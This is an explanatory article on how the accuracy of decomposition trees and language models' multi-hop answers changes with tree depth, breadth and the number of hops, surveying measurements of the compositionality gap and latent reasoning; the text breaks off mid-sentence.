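# How the accuracy of a final answer changes with the depth and breadth of a decomposition tree

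## Decomposition trees and how their accuracy is measured

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question that is too large to answer at once. A person or program splits the question into subquestions, splits those again if they are still too hard, answers the smallest ones directly, and combines the answers level by level into an answer to the original question. Researchers have built such trees with language models and measured how often the final answer is correct. They want to know how this accuracy changes as the tree gains levels (depth) or as each question is split into more subquestions (breadth).

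Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A much reduced version of their tree has seven questions:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful to riders?
    - How many people can each design carry?
    - How often will each run late or break down?
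  - Which costs less?
    - What does each cost to build?
    - What does each cost to maintain?

The four questions at the bottom go to people or models who answer them directly. Suppose they answer that design A takes 4 billion dollars to build and 3 billion to maintain, and design B takes 5 billion and 1 billion. Whoever answers "Which costs less?" adds up these figures without seeing any construction bids, and reports that B is cheaper, at 6 billion against 7. Answering the top question then requires weighing this verdict on cost against a verdict on usefulness, which takes a value judgement as well as facts. If the maintenance estimate for B had wrongly been 3 billion instead of 1, the addition would still be correct, but A would look cheaper, and the top question would be answered using the wrong verdict on cost.

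Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, reduce decomposition to two operations. "Decompose" requests the answer to a simpler task, and "Respond" produces an answer from the subanswers received so far, if any. Their pseudocode requests one subtask at a time, so a later subquestion can build on an earlier answer. They note that it is an open question how many natural tasks split well in this way.

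Much of the interest in the accuracy of the final answer comes from researchers working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that nobody can check as a whole. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person answers a hard question by giving subquestions to copies of a model and combining their answers. The model is then trained on the combined answers until it can roughly match the team on its own, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar idea to evaluation. An AI system that has learned an easier task helps the user evaluate a system that is learning a harder one. For example, a user judging a novel could rely on helpers that summarise the plot and check the grammar.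 In both schemes the person handles only small steps, often with no independent answer to the top question to compare against. Both schemes therefore depend heavily on whether small mistakes low in the tree grow or shrink on the way up, which Leike and colleagues list as an important open question.

### Terms, and a warning about numbering

The original question, together with its final answer, is the root of the tree. A piece that someone answers directly is a leaf. A node's depth is the number of steps between it and the root, and its height is the number of steps down to the farthest leaf below it, so the root has depth 0 and every leaf has height 0. The depth of the whole tree is the height of its root. The transit tree has depth 2. Its branching factor, or breadth, is also 2, because each node above the leaves combines two subanswers.

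Root accuracy is the share of cases in which the final answer is right. Node accuracy is the chance that one node gives the right output when its inputs are right. If a person is given a wrong maintenance figure and adds it up correctly, their addition doesn't lower node accuracy, but the wrong figure may lower root accuracy.

Published scores for single steps do not always follow this definition of node accuracy. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided decisions about value-added tax into five steps and compared each step's output with the correct record, regardless of the step's input. A step that inherits a mistake can therefore count as wrong even if it handled its input properly. Wu and colleagues, who worked on book summaries, had raters judge each summary only against the text the model was given, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary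 scores well. Only this second kind of score is close to node accuracy, so the two are not interchangeable.

Differences in numbering are even more likely to mislead readers. Wu and colleagues count depth from the root, as above. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses computation graphs, which are diagrams of an algorithm's run. Each node is a value, and each edge shows which earlier value went into it. The paper counts layers from the inputs and calls the node that holds the final output the "leaf". A high layer number in its charts therefore means a node close to the final answer, which in a decomposition tree would have a small depth and a large height.

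Papers also differ in how they count depth for systems that call themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) assigns a maximum recursion depth of 0 to a system that cannot call itself, while *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) assigns a depth of 1 to a model that makes no recursive calls. Comparing "depth 1" across the two papers therefore compares a system that delegates with one that does not.

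### The independence baseline

A little arithmetic gives a yardstick for the measurements. Take a full tree of depth d in which every node above the leaves has b children. It has one node at the top, b below it, b² below those, and so on down to b^d leaves. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

For b = 1, a plain chain, the total is simply d + 1. Now assume that every node has the same node accuracy p, that errors strike nodes independently, and that the final answer is right only if every node is right. Then

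root accuracy = p^N.

The exponent is the number of nodes, which grows much faster than the number of levels. With three subquestions per question the figures are:

| Tree depth | Nodes | Root accuracy, p = 0.98 | Root accuracy, p = 0.99 | Root accuracy, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 121 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

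These numbers are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in an experiment. They show what measured results would look like if independent errors were the only thing affecting accuracy. Under these assumptions, deep trees need very reliable nodes. To reach a root accuracy of 0.9 at depth 4, nodes could fail only about once in 1,150 times.

The baseline is less useful for comparing breadths. For a job with 81 leaves, splitting by threes takes four levels and 121 nodes, splitting by nines takes two levels and 91 nodes, and sending all 81 answers straight to the root takes 82 nodes. With p = 0.98, the accuracies are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.19. The flat tree scores highest only because the formula treats combining 81 answers as no harder than combining three.

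The independence assumption is the first to fail in practice. Santos describes the product of step accuracies as "a reference point, not an assumption", and notes that real accuracy can be higher or lower. It is higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when they spread over different cases or arise in the hand-offs between workers.

Even without error correction, accuracy can be far above the baseline that assumes independent errors, but only slightly below it. With 13 steps that are each right in 98 percent of cases, independence predicts 77 percent accuracy. If all the mistakes fall on the same 2 percent of cases, the other 98 percent come out entirely right. If no two mistakes fall on the same case, they spoil 26 percent of cases and leave 74 percent. A measured accuracy well above the baseline is therefore weak evidence that anything corrected errors along the way,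 since some cases may just be hard for every node.

Some systems correct errors, and Santos accounts for this with a simple term. If checks catch and repair a share q of a step's wrong outputs, the step's accuracy rises from p to p + (1 − p)q. Repairing half of all errors raises a step's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99, which raises the accuracy of the depth-4 tree in the table from 0.09 to 0.30. However, the checks must be able to detect the mistake. A tax record in the correct format that cites a plausible but wrong rule can pass them.

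A tree may also reach the right answer when some of its nodes are wrong. Dziri and colleagues prove a version of the baseline that allows for this. Suppose an algorithm applies one operation n times independently, each application fails with probability ε, and a flawless last step combines the results. Accuracy then stays below c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)^n, where c is an upper limit on the chance that wrong intermediate results combine into the right answer. They prove a similar bound for a chain, in which each step works on the output of the one before. If c is now an upper limit on the chance, at each step, that a chain with a wrong value returns to the right one, the upper bound on accuracy falls towards c/(c + ε) as the chain grows. With ε = 0.02, that limit is about 0.05 when c is 0.001, and 0.5 when c is 0.02. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is tiny in tasks like multiplication, where a wrong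 partial product rarely leads to the right total. For a yes-or-no question, c is unlikely to be tiny.

Christiano and colleagues observed the baseline's mechanism in a toy task where a hard-coded program replaced the person. The model had to predict where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. The system finds the position after 2k shuffles by finding the position after k, then the position k shuffles after that. At each further level, the combined system scored slightly lower than the model alone did one level down, because it needed several correct answers from that level.

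However, their wider argument requires only that subanswers "help at all", not that they be perfect. The transit decision, for example, can still be right if the maintenance estimate is somewhat off.

If partial success counts, accuracy can instead be measured by how many of the findings at the leaves survive into the final answer, as Rong He (2026) does in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. A finding has to pass only the nodes on its own path to the root, so the exponent is the number of levels instead of the number of nodes. If every node in the depth-4 tree keeps each finding with probability 0.98, about 92 percent of the 81 findings reach the root on average. When every node had to be right, the same tree and the same 0.98 gave a root accuracy of 0.09. The appropriate measure depends on the task, because a long multiplication with one wrong digit is wrong, while a research report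 with one missing source may still be usable. The paper's model also has a term for the purity of the information at the root, which treats any single error as total failure, and the paper concedes that this is too harsh.

The theory of reliable computation from unreliable parts, which goes back to John von Neumann in the 1950s, does not carry over directly to decomposition trees, according to the paper by He. In von Neumann's circuits, the inputs to a component are redundant copies of one another, so the good copies can outvote a bad one. The children of a node in a decomposition tree work on different parts of the job, so if the maintenance estimate is wrong, the construction estimate cannot outvote it.

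### Three experimental designs

Claims that accuracy falls with depth rest on three kinds of experiment, and people often treat them as one.

Some researchers test a system on increasingly hard tasks whose solutions need deeper graphs. Dziri and colleagues did this with multiplication, where longer numbers require a larger computation graph. Questions with more hops also need deeper graphs, a hop being one lookup or inference whose result the next one needs. When accuracy falls on these harder tasks, depth is only one of the things that changed. A longer multiplication also has a longer answer, and the model has probably seen fewer examples like it. These results therefore show how hard a task the system can handle, but not whether splitting a given task one level further would help.

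Other researchers run one pipeline on one task and score its output at every level. Wu and colleagues did this with summaries of passages, summaries of those summaries, and finally a summary of the whole book. Nodes at different levels do different work, since the lowest summarize a novelist's prose and the higher ones summarize a model's summaries. There is also no shallower tree for the same book to compare with.

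The remaining design uses the same questions throughout and changes only how deep the system may go. Zhang and colleagues ran the same benchmarks with maximum recursion depths from 0 to 3, using a system in which a model writes code to inspect a long text and can call models on pieces of it. Of the three designs, only this one separates the effect of depth from the difficulty of the questions.

Comparing systems by maximum depth also has weaknesses. A system allowed to go three levels down may stop at one, and the comparison can change more than depth. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested a plain model, a recursive system of depth 1 and one of depth 2 on the same questions. The step from the plain model to depth 1 adds both the programming environment and the calls to other models. Zhang and colleagues can separate the effects of the two because their depth-0 system has the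 environment without the calls. Wang also ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so a single question can move a score by five points.

Santos applied the same logic to how finely a task is split, keeping the five tax decisions, the tools and the checks fixed while varying the number of workers sharing the decisions. Accuracy was 0.72 with one worker, 0.83 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.77 with five, on 40 cases with five runs each. None of the four preplanned main comparisons stayed significant after correction for multiple testing, so the results don't establish that accuracy peaks in the middle. One of the four compared the two-worker version with a single agent that had a similar budget of text to read and write. The single agent scored 0.765, close enough that the larger budget, rather than the split, could account for the two-worker version's lead over one worker.

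## The compositionality gap in two-hop questions

To find the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a person has to look up who the author is (John Boyne) and then when he was born (1971). The second lookup requires the answer to the first, which makes this two-hop question the smallest chain in which one step depends on another. Boyne, who links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity.

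Language models often get a two-hop question wrong even when they answer both of its single-hop parts correctly. Ofir Press and colleagues measured this failure in their 2022 paper, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers wrongly, among those whose single-hop parts it answers correctly.

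Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 two-hop questions and, separately, the single-hop questions that make them up. The model gets both parts right for 80 of the 100. It answers 48 of those 80 correctly in their two-hop form and fails on the other 32, so the gap is 32/80, or 40 percent. The remaining 20 questions don't count toward the gap, so if the model guesses three of them correctly, its overall accuracy rises from 48 to 51 percent but the gap stays at 40 percent.

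Leaving out those 20 questions separates a failure to combine facts from a lack of facts. A model that has the facts for all 100 questions but combines them correctly only half the time scores 50 percent and has a gap of 50 percent. A model that has the facts for only 50 questions and always combines them correctly also scores 50 percent, but its gap is zero.

The independence baseline also predicts a gap of zero, because it places all errors inside the nodes and the gap covers only cases in which both lookups work when tested separately. A large gap therefore points to a loss between the lookups that the baseline leaves out. Part of it may be unreliability, since a model that names the right author once may not do so under a different wording. If each lookup worked 95 percent of the time on a fresh wording, about 10 percent of two-hop questions would fail for that reason alone. Most measured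 gaps are several times larger.

### Model size

Press and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) recount in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* that single-hop accuracy rose faster with model size than two-hop accuracy did, so the gap did not shrink. Two-hop accuracy can still improve a lot while the gap stays the same. For example, if a smaller model answers both parts correctly for 40 questions and combines them correctly for 24, and a larger model does so for 80 and 48, two-hop accuracy doubles but the gap is 40 percent in both.

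Later measurements don't support the survey's general conclusion that the ability to reason does not depend on a model's size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 3 family the gap falls from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 39 percent at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open family, it falls from 74 percent at 1 billion to 49 percent at 32 billion. The gains tail off at larger sizes, with no improvement between the 70-billion Llama model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one.

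These figures pool four tasks with 100 questions each: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling it, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap varied widely by task, from 20 to 100 percent across all 18 tasks in the paper for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The gaps of different models also cover different sets of questions. A larger model stores more obscure facts, so its gap may include harder questions that a smaller model's gap leaves out.

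### Self-ask

Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask. It builds on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In self-ask, those steps are follow-up questions and their answers. The model uses each answer to write the next question until it can answer the original one. For the example above, the first follow-up would be who wrote the book (John Boyne), and the second would be what year Boyne was born (1971). Because each follow-up is a complete question, a program can also pass it to a search engine and give the model the result.

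According to Plaat and colleagues, self-ask beat ordinary chain of thought by a few percentage points on three benchmarks of multi-hop questions. The gain is modest, but chain of thought is a strong baseline because it already gets the model to write down the bridge entity. Writing out any steps at all makes a far larger difference. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested GPT-4o on two-hop questions whose parts it could answer. It got 92.8 percent right with a chain of thought, but only 7.6 percent with latent reasoning, which means answering at once with no written steps.

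Models that OpenAI and DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering show a smaller effect in the same direction. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 18 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, against 49 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31 percent, against 41 percent for V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than their use of written steps, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause.

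When a model writes out its steps, a two-hop question becomes a small decomposition tree, and an error at either step can make the final answer wrong, as in the independence baseline. For example, a model that names the wrong author will probably give the wrong person's birth year. A search engine lowers that risk, but it also supplies facts the model lacked, so a higher score with search does not necessarily mean the model has become better at combining facts.

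### Shortcuts that hide the gap

The two measurements of GPT-4o without written steps differ widely, and much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. A gap of 49 percent means that the model combined the facts it had 51 percent of the time, while Yang and colleagues found 7.6 percent.

One of their examples is the question "In which country did the Summer Olympics take place in Scarlett Johansson's birth year?" The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without identifying 1984. Johansson's name and "United States" occur together in many documents, so the model may have learned to connect them directly. It may also favour the United States whenever the answer must be a country. Either shortcut makes the gap look smaller than it is.

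Yang and colleagues built a test that blocks both. They generated about 100,000 candidate questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed every one whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, leaving 7,232 questions. These documents stood in for the private training data of commercial models. They then gave each model versions with the identifying details missing, such as "the year the person was born", and dropped a question if the model still answered it correctly. They also dropped cases where the model wrote out the intermediate answer despite instructions not to.

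Of the 41 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 8.4 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 7.6 percent. The paper calls these scores latent composability. Subtracting them from 100 percent gives the compositionality gap, which is about 92 percent for both models. On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but no such precautions, scores were about three times as high on average. To compare model sizes fairly, the researchers used only questions whose parts every model in the comparison could answer. Larger models did slightly better on these questions. GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro led the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4.

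This also makes the GPT-3 result look less secure. Yang and colleagues found the subject and the answer together in at least one document of a public training corpus for 85.3 percent of the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used. A shortcut was therefore available, though this doesn't show that GPT-3 used it. If it did, the true gap was larger than the published one.

GPT-4o's 7.6 percent also depends on which kinds of question survived the filter. The model combined the facts 84.5 percent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7 percent of the time when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, so the overall score is close to the score for year questions alone. An even mix of the two would have given about 45 percent. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text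 more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. The type of bridge made much less difference with chain of thought.

Even a correct latent answer need not involve two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using the logit lens, which translates the model's internal state at each stage of processing into the words it most resembles. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director at any earlier stage. The lens can miss information that the model stores in some other form, but a second decoding method gave similar results. Whether the bridge entity showed up was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so answering directly is not simply a less accurate method.

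Some latent answers do seem to come from combining separate facts. Because the makers of OLMo 7B published its training text in order, Yang and colleagues could check that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same stretch of text. They examined 110 cases in which the model learned both single facts and was unlikely to be guessing. The model answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first.

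### Experiments with invented facts

When training data is private, no filter can completely rule out shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on made-up facts about fictional people. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay's birth city is Showing. The two facts appeared in separate documents, so nothing linked Russ directly to Showing.

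The data contained 693 of these pairs. For 450, the models also trained on the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that they could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts, and the two-hop questions about these pairs formed the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings to keep the models from memorising one sentence.

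All four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but scored at chance without one. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right answer was then about as likely as a random answer from the test set.

One possible cause was the order in which a model stores its facts. These models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed sequence of layers. If Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. So the researchers trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy without written steps did not improve. The order could not have been the whole problem, since about half the pairs would be in the right order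 by chance, giving accuracy of around 50 percent even without this training. Training the model to represent the bridge entity internally didn't help either.

Llama 3 did answer some of the two-hop questions without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered some when only one of the facts was invented. For instance, the model learned that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language, which requires a real fact from its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered more than 99 percent of the questions about the invented fact, about 65 percent of those about the real one, and roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions. A rough calculation from these averages still puts the gap near 70 percent. But since no training text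 connected Nadia to Scala's creator, a memorised link cannot explain the correct two-hop answers.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the bridge entity's two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Those two internal forms may not match, in which case the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. Writing out the intermediate step removes the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as ordinary text. This doesn't explain why one real fact should make such a difference, a question Balesni and colleagues left open.

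### Why the second lookup fails

In 2026 several teams trained small models from scratch, which let them control every fact the models saw. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend. The people were split into two groups, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. The training text included both single facts and combined facts, such as a friend's birthday, for the first group, but only single facts for the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on the remaining quarter and the second group.

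When the original training text contained no combined facts, the models answered up to 97 percent of single-hop questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions. In the best of nine formats, adding combined facts raised two-hop accuracy to 76 percent for the people in the first group whom the researchers had kept out of fine-tuning. For the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every format. Some formats also lowered single-hop accuracy for this group, in one case to 40 percent, which would explain part of the failure. But in the best format, two-hop accuracy for the group was still 1 percent, although single-hop accuracy was 82 percent.

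The wording of the combined facts also affected two-hop accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 2 percent when the only added text gave both the friend's name and birthday, but rose to 54 percent with ordinary sentences that omitted the name, as the test questions do.

Karmim and colleagues read these results as evidence that a model must see a person in combined facts before it can answer two-hop questions about them. But Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who never appeared in a combined fact, and that is hard to reconcile with their reading. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers a way to reconcile the two because it varies each hop separately.

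Their model, an 8-layer transformer, learned 40,000 abstract facts, each linking one symbol to another through a relation. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions, but these drew on only 95 percent of the facts. The model saw the other 5 percent only as single facts. The test questions fell into four groups, depending on whether each fact had featured in two-hop training:

| First fact used in two-hop training? | Second fact used in two-hop training? | Standard model | Looped model, accuracy |
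|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | perfect | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | partial success, late in training | 0.97 |
| Yes | No | near chance | 0.97 |
| No | No | near chance | 0.84 |

The standard model needed only the second fact to have appeared in two-hop training, which would explain the results with invented facts. The question about Nadia's favourite language has a new first fact, but the second, about who created Scala, comes from the original training, where it may well have appeared in combination with other facts. In the fully invented pairs, the second fact was also new, as it was in the second group of Karmim and colleagues, whose friends all came from within the group. This explanation is an inference from three separate experimental designs, since nobody knows which combinations were in Llama 3's original training data.

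Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to where in the model facts are looked up. On two-hop questions, the model had found the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8, and the layers above then had to use it to look up the second fact. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that the model has seen only on its own. In support of this, the researchers found that a linear formula could predict almost everything the upper layers did with single facts, but much less of what they did with two-hop questions at layer 5.

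Their remedy was a looped model, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The model therefore runs the same layers twice, and a lookup learned for the first pass is also available on the second. This repaired most of the failure, as the table's last column shows. It also made the two forms of the bridge entity more alike, as expected from the suggestion by Balesni and colleagues. The researchers compared the entity's form at layer 5, where it is the result of a lookup, with its form at layer 1, where it is an input. On a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. With real facts from Wikidata in ordinary language, looped models scored between 0.62 and 0.79 when the second fact had not appeared in a two-hop question during training.

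Changing the training data can also close the gap, without any change to the model's design. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a similar set-up with 200 symbols. They showed the model each single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. Accuracy on two-hop questions about facts that the model had otherwise seen only singly rose from near zero to perfect. The method failed when the shifted format included only these facts and not those used in the two-hop training. It also failed when the researchers removed all the two-hop examples. The model apparently needs some facts to appear both in two-hop questions and in the shifted format, to connect what it has learned about combining facts with the new ones.

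These are tiny models in artificial worlds, and larger models train on text that mixes single and combined facts in unknown proportions. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) comes closer to ordinary practice, with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of filtered web text. The paper includes a two-hop test with every fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall any from training. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then names three others, each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of these others.

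Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 percent, and almost every model came within 5 points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 percent. A model would get the same score if it combined the facts for a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. On single-hop questions in the same format, without the extra text, all the models scored at least 99 percent, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the added hop.

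Llama 3 8B, which is no larger than Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, answered some questions of this kind when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt. But its close relative Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu's models, and the version of Llama 3 8B that Balesni and colleagues used had also been trained further to follow instructions. Eight billion parameters is also small by late-2026 standards, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more data may well do better. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple two-hop examples into the training text early on, and doubts that a model which has just learned to combine two facts silently could combine three. Results from the small models of Karmim and colleagues give that doubt some support. The models correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about one group of people, but only about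 1 percent of three-hop questions about the same group.

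## Accuracy as the number of hops grows

Two-hop questions test whether a model can combine facts at all, but measuring how quickly accuracy falls as a chain gets longer requires questions with more hops. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured this by requiring commercial models to answer questions of two, three and four hops by latent reasoning.

Each question starts from something with a whole number as its answer, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The number then picks out something else: a US state by the order in which the states joined the union, an element by its atomic number, or a prizewinner by year. More hops can follow, for example to the state's flower or to the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born, which is again a number. Questions of each length, with their solutions, look like this:

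- Two hops: who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium? (43, so 1943; George de Hevesy)
- Three hops: take Pushkin's age at death and find the state that joined the union in that position. What is its flower? (37; Nebraska; goldenrod)
- Four hops: add magnesium's atomic number to 1900 and find that year's Nobel laureate in literature. Which element has the laureate's day of birth as its atomic number? (12; Gerhart Hauptmann; the 15th; phosphorus)

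To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose steps with so many possible results that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so training text is unlikely to link the start directly to the end. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which appears so often with the president's name that going from one to the other would hardly count as a hop. The individual facts were not the obstacle, at least for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

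Without written reasoning, scores were far lower:

| Model | Filler tokens | Two hops | Three hops | Three hops, if hops were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 60% | 34% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46% | 18% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 17% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | best of several prompts | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score nearly doubled when the prompt included filler tokens (text without content, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

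The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go straight to the answer, put 20 solved examples in the prompt, and counted as wrong any reply that came back with reasoning. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. But the service that relayed the replies may have failed to pass on some reasoning, which would have raised the scores. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate at a bit under 10 percent, partly because the model still failed at four hops.

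### A steeper fall than independent hops predict

The last column of the table applies the independence baseline. If two hops succeed together 60 percent of the time, each succeeds about 77 percent of the time, and three should succeed together 46 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34 percent on three hops. For four hops the baseline is 36 percent, but the model's measured score was near chance. Opus 4's accuracy also fell faster than the baseline predicts. GPT-4's did not, but its scores are so low that lucky guesses could account for much of them.

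The calculation assumes that all hops are equally hard, but longer questions may contain harder facts. When Greenblatt limited the two-hop questions to facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. For Opus 4, changing the facts mattered almost as much as adding a third hop, which lowered its score by 24 points. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall comes from the extra hop. Still, harder facts alone are very unlikely to explain why Gemini scored near chance on four-hop questions when the calculation predicted 36 percent, because those questions use the same kinds of step as the shorter ones.

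To test whether Opus 4.5 could follow a chain when it didn't have to recall the facts, Greenblatt gave it a lookup table for every hop, such as a list of each year's prizewinner, and repeated the question and tables. The model still had to answer immediately. It answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions, although it had done worse than Opus 4 when recalling the facts from memory. The task is much simpler with tables because the model only has to match strings, but the result shows that the model could follow three links without writing anything down.

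Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found the same difference in open models with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata and removed any chain that directly linked entities more than one step apart. To test memory, they kept only chains in which the model knew each individual fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions.

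Even with the facts in the prompt, each hop beyond the third reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the one before. Kimi scored 99 percent on three hops, 81 on four, 58 on five and 29 on six. If every hop had failed as rarely as the first three did, Kimi would have scored 98 percent on six. The faster decline is what one would expect if a model can take only a limited number of hops before it has to produce an answer.

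Chains of this kind also give the model only one route to follow. Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, written out as a list of connections, and asked for a node exactly two steps from a given one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a node two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

### Why layers limit latent hops

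A hop that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer of the transformer. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that answers immediately can run out of them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues that located the bridge entity in early layers and the second hop in later ones. Copying the model's internal state from a late layer back to an earlier one gave the model a second chance at the lookup and corrected up to 66 percent of its wrong answers.

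Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they do not add layers. They also cannot carry a result back to the first layer, because the filler is the same whatever the model has computed. Brauer and colleagues studied filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using the logit lens to read intermediate values. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 without filler formed the values in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, the values formed in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots, and longer filler raised accuracy from 31 to as much as 61 percent.

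The gain was smaller on two-hop questions about the letters of a name, where DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61 to 70 percent and Kimi K2's from 69 to 75. As filler, dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question did not help. To check that the models used the filler, the researchers took the internal states at the filler positions for one question and inserted them while the model was answering another. The answer to the first question then moved sharply up the model's ranking of possible answers, from 96th to 11th place in one task.

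How many hops a given number of layers allows depends on where the facts are. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analysed a task with all the links in the text. The model looks at the last letter of a string, finds that letter's previous occurrence, and moves to the letter that followed it. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c". They proved that a transformer can take k such hops with

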